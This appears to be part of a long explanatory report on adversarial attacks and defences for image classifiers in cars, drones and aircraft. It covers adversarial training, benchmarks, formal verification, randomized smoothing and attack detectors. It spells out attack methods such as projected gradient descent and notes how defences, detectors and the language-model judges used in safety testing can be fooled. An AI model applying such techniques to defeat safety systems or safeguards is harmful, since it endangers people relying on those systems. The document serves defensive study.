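Lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle for someone attacking a car. Wang and colleagues were experts and had help from the attacks' inventors, yet 28 of their 30 combinations failed. A language model could have rebuilt the three attacks faster, but the team still would not have known which network each car used. They would still have had to print the signs, put them up and drive past them, and testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car.

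Cheap programming also helps attackers who never compute a gradient. In a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not optimising an adversarial example. Agents can write such tools too. If they lower the cost of both simple and sophisticated attacks, criminals have little reason to switch to the sophisticated ones while the simple ones still work.

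Raff and colleagues warn that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise companies to plan for more robust models in the long run, though in the 2025 version of their paper they still argue that most applications may not need such models immediately. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the same agents to attack their own products before selling them. Manufacturers have access to the network's internals, which outsiders usually lack, so they have a good chance of being the first to find a weakness like the one in the stop-sign function.

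## How does robustness training work, and what does it cost?

In adversarial training, the main form of robustness training, a manufacturer attacks its own network and trains it on those attacks. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this raises accuracy under small attacks from almost zero to about 75%. But the network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, training takes far more computing power, and the protection covers only the kinds of change used in training.

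### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, f_θ(x + δ) is its output for the altered picture, y is the correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10 it usually contains every δ that changes each value by at most 8/255, but a defender can choose another set. The team that attacked Gmail's file sorter, for example, trained it against changes of up to 15 bytes.

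The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. Training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version for CIFAR-10:

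1. Start from a random change δ within the budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered picture.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the picture has taken ten steps.

A value that starts 5/255 above the original and keeps rising moves to 7/255, then to the limit of 8/255 instead of 9/255. Ten steps can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so a poor starting point has little effect. Recomputing the gradient at each step matters because a direction that raises the loss at first may not keep raising it.

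In each step of adversarial training, the program takes a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures, alters each one with a ten-step attack, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It then discards those pictures, because they were made to fool the network with its old weights, and attacks the next batch from scratch. The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A weaker attack would take less, but the network might learn to resist only that attack.

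TRADES, a 2019 variant behind several of the best CIFAR-10 models, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f_θ(x), y) + β × difference between f_θ(x) and f_θ(x + δ)

The first part penalises wrong answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, even if the original output was wrong. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. In theory, a larger β should lower clean accuracy but raise robust accuracy. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found 5 to be the best value, so designers have to tune β for each type of network.

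More training data makes a much bigger difference. Adversarially trained networks overfit easily, so they resist attacks on the training pictures better than attacks on new ones, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Researchers therefore add millions of synthetic pictures from diffusion models, the type of network behind many AI image generators. Using only real pictures, Wu and colleagues got 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. Adding nine synthetic pictures for every real one raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on synthetic pictures and got 71.7% robust accuracy, though the generators had learned from CIFAR-10.

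Small networks do much worse than the record-setting ones. In the comparisons in *Robust Alignment* (2026), two published methods gave a small network about 50% robust accuracy and 81% to 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A drone with a weak processor may be limited to accuracy closer to these figures than to the records.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testing a defence with a weak attack overstates its robustness. Some defences also make gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust, which is called gradient masking. AutoAttack addresses both problems with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of them targets particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't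 stop it. A picture counts towards the network's robustness score only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks have no settings to tune, so a defender can't weaken the test by tuning them badly.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts defences that work mainly by obstructing gradients, such as networks that add randomness to their answers. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack and RobustBench are still the standard tools. However, researchers have broken some defences that scored well under AutoAttack by designing attacks specifically for them, and only a mathematical proof could rule out a stronger attack. The scores are most trustworthy for plain adversarial training, which doesn't interfere with gradients.

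The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may omit better ones. The ImageNet leaderboard omits a model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) that beats its top entry by almost nine percentage points. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with half the perturbation budget for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10.

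| Test and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench, from Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Convolutional network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of RobustBench, from Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

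Even the best CIFAR-10 network gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, although it only has to tell apart ten easy categories, such as cats and ships.

### Would more computing finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale alone could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data it has the form

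loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays constant. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 AI chips of the time. The group's own network, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy, took more than 10²¹ operations.

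According to the formula, earlier record holders used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third the size of the previous best scored about one percentage point higher. Halving a network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more training, which is worthwhile for a car or drone that has to run the network many times a second.

To find out why the curve levels off, the group examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that its best network got wrong under attack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the altered pictures. The people were right on about 64% of them on average. If they would also have recognised all the pictures the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

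The group judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like a different animal or vehicle, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In some others, the object had become unrecognisable. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what people see in this way. A robust network does not respond to faint patterns, so the attacker has to change features that people use too, and a change of eight brightness steps can be enough to do this in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels.

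This weakens the usual claim that an attacked picture always looks the same to a person, but it doesn't explain most of the network's errors, because the other 1,902 pictures were still recognisable by the group's standard. Removing the invalid pictures from the test raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team. They also favour people, because the pictures were optimised to fool the network rather than a human.

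### The cost on ordinary pictures

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with published results for ordinary networks.

| Test and budget | Robust networks | Their mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary network | Mean gap to a matched architecture |
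|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and the cost there is more than twice as high on either measure. Finer distinctions seem to depend more on details that an attacker can alter.

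For a company choosing a network for a product, the relevant accuracy gap is the one between the robust network and the best network available. Part of that gap exists because researchers who study robustness often use older or smaller designs. The matched comparison comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it is imperfect because about half the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one, and the ordinary networks had different training data. With exact matches only, the mean gaps run from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

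Averages over networks since 2018 also overstate how much clean accuracy a designer would lose today. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which isn't among the 186, is only 3.7 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model is more accurate on clean images than the median ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison, though seven points below the best.

Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can matter a great deal in a safety-critical system. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered pictures, while the most robust one misclassifies 6.4%, almost 13 times as many. If the ordinary network fails on every picture that attackers alter, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when they alter more than about 7% of all pictures. This is close to the threshold in Ian Goodfellow's example.

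Researchers disagree about whether robustness training must reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time, while hundreds of faint textures together give it 99% of the time. An attacker who can make only small changes to a picture can reverse the textures but not the shape. A network that relies on the textures scores 99% on ordinary pictures and almost nothing under attack, while one that ignores them scores 90% on both. A theoretical analysis from 2019, which Bunzel cites, concluded that this trade-off is inherent, but later papers argued that better training could reduce or remove it. The experiments with synthetic data give the later papers some support. Adding data raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each, so much of the apparent trade-off in smaller experiments came from a shortage of data. However, no robust network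 has yet matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Robots that crash more often

Errors can compound in a robot as they do in lane keeping, so a small loss of accuracy can lead to a crash. An early study found that robots performed worse overall with adversarial training, and concluded that the method wasn't ready for robot learning. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether newer techniques changed that conclusion, comparing 456 models on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition.

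In the driving test, a network estimated the curve of the road from a camera image and steered a simulated car. The researchers trained five kinds of network on summer and winter drives, with attack budgets from 0 to 8 brightness steps, and added a network trained with small adversarial changes to its weights. Each trained network then made 400 runs, 100 each in summer, in winter, in autumn and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

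Larger convolutional networks and vision transformers held up best under heavy adversarial training. But with the larger budgets, no model could drive safely, even in the seasons it had trained on, and no adversarially trained model could handle autumn or night. A smoother activation function, which had helped on standard image tests, made the driving worse. Across the three tasks, the new techniques improved results by a few percentage points, while adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by about ten times as much.

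The convolutional and transformer networks in the driving test had at most 7.7 million parameters, and adversarial training has improved since, so today's driving networks might lose much less performance. Standard image tests are still not enough for choosing a design, because a designer who relied only on them would have chosen the activation function that caused more crashes.

### Changes outside the budget

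Adversarial training exposes a network only to changes in the set S. Training at 8/255 therefore doesn't include changes of 16/255, the limit that Ghosh and colleagues used against medical vision-language models. The network may still resist some larger changes, but the published score for 8/255 doesn't measure how many.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when an attack is limited by a different distance from the one used in training. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. Wang and colleagues list an earlier ImageNet network that was 56.2% accurate within the ℓ∞ budget it had trained for, but only 23.9% accurate within an ℓ1 budget of 75, which is enough to turn 25 of the picture's 50,176 pixels from black to white. Their own much larger network fell from 71.0% to 46.7%. For ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an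 average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across distances.

A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels can use up to 100 times that ℓ1 budget, and many of its pixels will also break the ℓ∞ limit. Designers can include patches in training, but they first have to decide on sizes, positions and lighting, and they need an attack that searches all of these well. The same goes for rotation, glare or a scratched lens, and designers have to anticipate each change before they can train the network on it.

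In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody has specified the change to an image. They took four of the best robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

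Each of the four networks matched people's choices on its own pictures between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because when two networks always give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person each time. But the narrow range shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People mostly found the pictures clear enough to classify, yet robust networks were still confidently wrong about many of them. An attacker who is free to submit any picture could exploit such errors without staying within a perturbation budget.

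### Do scale and foundation models help?

Larger networks are more robust, provided that the training data grows too. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, their second-largest type of network was barely more robust than a network half its size. With ten times as many pictures, the larger network's lead grew to 2.2 points. The record robustness of 71.0% came from a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion pictures from the web, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

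Training at this scale was feasible only with shortcuts. Most of it used shrunken images and weak attacks of one or two steps, followed by a short phase with full-sized images and three-step attacks. The largest model still took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

A theoretical result described by Lechner and colleagues may explain why robust networks need to be large. About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples, but fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't change the output much, takes at least n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, that is about 154 million parameters. Real networks don't have to fit every picture perfectly, so the formula is more useful for explaining why robust networks need to be large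 than for choosing their exact size.

Most foundation models have not gone through adversarial training, and their size alone doesn't protect them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes them as vulnerable to attacks, distorted pictures and unfamiliar data, and the attacks on pathology models and GPT-5 support this. Size does help with accidental damage to a picture, such as the noise, blur and similar faults tested in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Among models trained on the same two billion pictures, moving from a medium-sized network to a large one cut the average failure rate from 33.3% to 22.0%. Raising the number of pictures from 400 million to two billion, with nearly the same network, cut it only from 38.4% to 37.5%. Neither result measures resistance to an attacker. A designer who adapts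 a foundation model for a car still has to add adversarial training or choose a model that has already been through it.

### Language models

Rando and colleagues argue that language models make the problem harder to define, solve and measure. The min-max formula helps show why, because none of its parts applies well to language models.

For language models, the set S no longer has a natural limit. An attacker who alters a picture of a cat mustn't turn it into a picture of a dog, because "dog" would then be the right answer. A harmful reply from a language model is harmful whatever the input was, so researchers let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. The loss L is also hard to define, because a label can be checked against the correct one but no formula defines a harmful reply. Researchers usually use another language model to judge replies, but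 it can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

Finding the worst-case attack is also harder for language models. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can change a pixel by 2/255, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. In 2025, people writing prompts by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Developers who train a model on known attacks therefore can't tell how close those attacks are to the worst case. They also have no single measure like clean accuracy to show how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. Safety tests don't show this, since a useless model that refuses every request would pass most of them.

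Robots that take instructions in words fall between image classifiers and language models. The robots' designers can't list every harmful sentence, but they can define some harmful movements, such as an arm entering the space where a person is standing, and train and test against those.

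## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger one might still succeed. An engineer who has to show that a braking system fails less than once in a billion hours needs a bound that covers every input in some range, including untested ones.

Certified robustness gives such a bound through a proof that no change to an input within the budget alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a network's accuracy under AutoAttack can't be lower than its certified accuracy, since no attack within the budget works on a proved input. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy under attack of 75%, its true robust accuracy is between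 60% and 75%.

### Formal verification and ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that simulations can't rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

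A verifier starts from a range for each input and works out the range of each output, layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called a ReLU. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. If the lowest possible score for "clear of conflict" is above the highest possible score for "strong left", the network can't advise "clear of conflict" for any input in the starting ranges.

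Simple ranges quickly become too wide, because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other. If a and b are always equal and each lies between 0 and 1, a − b is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can get exact answers by splitting each ReLU into two cases, one where it passes its input on and one where it outputs zero. With 300 ReLUs, as in each ACAS Xu network, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by tightening the ranges during the search. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

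Their program took more than five hours to prove that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, which gave the developers a specific error they could fix by retraining. Around one chosen input, it proved that changes of up to 0.025 never altered the advisory. It also found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

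Verifiers are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure isn't always dangerous. In 2017, one property failed on 35 networks because they tended to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft was far away, and the researchers accepted this behaviour. One of the three programs, Vibecheck, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code and came second overall, with no wrong answers.

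### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The table shows how the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
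| Classifier for TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning program had no trouble with the largest network, though some of the questions about that network concern a change to a single pixel. No program proved robustness for any question about the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundred times smaller. For 36 of those 45 questions, no proof was possible, because the winner found an adversarial example.

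Verifiers can also be wrong. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. ACT may have a better method, but the test left out most pictures with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network in the aircraft or car rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to a boundary can differ from the proved one.

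Robustness is harder to prove for networks that use camera images, because nobody can write down which pixel values amount to "a pedestrian ahead". An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and an engineer can use them to describe "another aircraft close ahead". For images, verifiers therefore usually check small changes around individual test pictures. In one set of problems in the competition, they check whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set puts an image generator in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, so that the verifier can vary the aircraft's position and angle instead of the pixels. Those proofs hold only for pictures the generator can produce.

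### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues list is 35.49%, from a network with 57.19% clean accuracy. With a budget of 2/255, certified accuracy is 66.04% and clean accuracy is 83.54%. Even these networks are slow to check, and across six of them, 5% of the questions were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

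*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the search by building networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, measured in ℓ2 distance. If such a network's score is 0.6 above a threshold, no input change smaller than 0.6 can bring it below. This works for networks with up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, the best network's clean accuracy was 92.7%, and its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a distance of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, which is much harder, clean accuracy was only 41.0% and certified accuracy was 22.4% at a distance of 1.

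### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, without examining its internals. It makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so that change can shift the vote only a little.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

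R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used this formula for the distance from a picture to a linear classifier's nearest error, with p as the share of correct answers in noise. It reappears here because a linear classifier is the worst case in the proof. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, then among all networks that give the winning label to a share p of the original noisy copies, that share falls most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). For any of these networks, the label therefore keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which is true whenever d is less than R.

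For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, so

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The label still has at least 91% of the vote after a change of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a change of length 1.

In a CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker with a budget of 1.16 can shift every colour value by about five steps out of 255. In a 224 × 224 picture, the same budget allows less than one step per value because it is spread over 49 times as many values. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

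### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and replaced p with a cautious lower limit, chosen to keep the risk of overstating the radius to at most 0.1%. To establish p = 0.99 with that confidence, about 99.1% of the copies must agree. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

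Even a unanimous vote can establish only a limited radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.75 if 100 copies all receive the same label, 1.60 if 10,000 do and 1.91 if 100,000 do. A 0.1% risk of a false certificate may also be too high for a safety-critical system, because a car that certified 1,000 pictures a day could get one false certificate a day. Reducing the risk to one in a billion lowers the largest radius only slightly, from 1.91 to about 1.77.

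A moving car can't wait 110 seconds. It could skip computing the radius and only take the vote, which took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But with so few copies, the vote was too close on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and the system abstained, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also push the vote towards a tie, even with a change inside the certified radius, which forces the system to abstain and leaves the car dependent on its fallback.

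Newer versions remove the noise with a diffusion model before the network sees the picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the cleaned-up pictures hard to classify. Their certified ImageNet accuracy was 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1, compared with 49% and 37% in 2019. They certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 74% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Each certificate required 10,000 runs of a denoiser with 552 million parameters. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times as fast, but diffusion-based methods still have higher certified accuracy on ImageNet.

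Certified accuracy is lower on medical images. For chest X-rays, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 61.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.

### Covering up patches

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a small ℓ2 radius is no protection against it. *PatchCleanser* (2021) proves robustness to patches by covering parts of the picture. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it:

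1. Classify one copy of the picture for each mask.
2. If all the copies get the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, take each copy that disagrees with the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If its label never changes, return that label.
4. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

A test picture is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one masked copy hides it completely, so that copy gets the right label and keeps it under every second mask. A copy with the wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks will hide the patch and change the label to the right one. A wrong label therefore can't stay the same under every second mask, however well the attacker knows the defence.

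*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Traffic signs are harder because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that the defence certified only 4.8% of signs with a normally trained network. Training the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0%.

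Accuracy under actual patch attacks rose much less, from 74.6% to 85.7%. With normal training, the true robust accuracy could have been anywhere between 4.8% and 74.6%. The new training narrowed that range from about 70 percentage points to 26, which may matter more to a safety engineer than the 11-point gain in accuracy under attack.

### Certified and tested figures side by side

| Test and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
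|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial training | 93.6% | none | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Training for narrow ranges | 57.19% | 35.49% | no figure |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 75.2% | 62.8% | no figure |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Adversarial training | 83.9% | none | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | no figure |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 79% | 64% | no figure |
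| ImageNet, 2% patch | PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | no figure |
| Traffic signs, one patch | Masks with matching training | no figure | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Only the first two rows compare networks with and without a proof at the same perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network classifies more images correctly under the strongest standard attack than the certified network does under no attack. An engineer who chose the certified network would accept many more errors on ordinary images in exchange for protection against attacks that nobody has found yet.

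### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its perturbation budget. A 50 × 50-pixel sticker that turns white pixels black has an ℓ2 length of about 87, or 75 times the radius in the worked example. Patch certificates are closer to real attacks, but they hold only for patches up to a set size. *CertMask* (2025), a masking defence, uses squares covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign, and a mask that hid them all might hide most of the sign. Projected light and scratched lenses don't fit either kind of budget.

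Certifying robustness to larger changes isn't always better. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of up to 8/255 made some CIFAR-10 pictures look like a different animal. A certificate covering such changes would guarantee the original label even when people would no longer agree with it.

The certified answer may also be wrong. A network that labels every sign "stop" is perfectly robust at any radius. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers because researchers have labels for their test pictures. A car on the road has no such labels, so certifying a new picture proves only that similar pictures would get the same answer. The ACAS Xu proofs are stronger in this respect because each property specifies which advice is acceptable throughout a region.

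Those proofs still assume the measurements are correct. If an attacker makes the sensors report an aircraft in the wrong place, a fully verified network will give the correct advice for that false position. The properties also concern one advisory at a time, so they don't show that a series of advisories keeps the two aircraft apart when a real aircraft responds with delays.

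## How does detection work, and why have detectors been broken?

A detector judges whether an input looks adversarial and does not have to find the right label. Florian Tramèr has proved that this is in principle nearly as hard as classifying correctly under attack, although it seems easier. Adding a detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so it worsens performance on ordinary inputs only through false alarms.

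Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs they flag, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs they let through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, even a 1% false-positive rate means 18 false alarms a minute.

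Accuracy alone hides this trade-off. On a test set that is half harmless and half adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack while flagging 80% of the harmless inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that adversarial inputs almost always get lower suspicion scores than harmless ones.

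### Four kinds of detector

As a picture passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its activations. A Mahalanobis detector checks whether these are typical of any class the network knows:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record the activations of one layer.
2. Compute the average activations of each class, μ, and a matrix Σ that describes how widely activations usually spread around these averages in each direction.
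3. For a new picture with activations f(x), compute the squared distance to each class average, (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).
4. Flag the picture if even the nearest class is farther away than the threshold.

The term Σ⁻¹ makes a given distance count for less in directions where activations vary a lot. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A picture 10 units from the average in the first activation is one standard deviation away, which is ordinary. A picture 10 units from the average in the second is ten standard deviations away, so the detector flags it.

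Feature squeezing runs the network on a picture and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some blur, then adds up the differences between the probabilities the network gives each class. If "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the total is 1.4 out of a possible 2, and the detector flags the picture. Simplification should change the network's answer less for an ordinary picture than for one with an attacker's finely tuned pattern. But simplification doesn't reliably erase the pattern. With 16 colour levels spaced 17 steps apart, rounding removes an eight-step change from about half the values and turns it into a 17-step change in the rest.

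Developers can also train a second network to recognise attacks. They alter a copy of every training picture to fool the classifier, label the originals "natural" and the altered copies "adversarial", and train the second network to tell them apart. In some versions, this network receives the classifier's activations instead of the picture.

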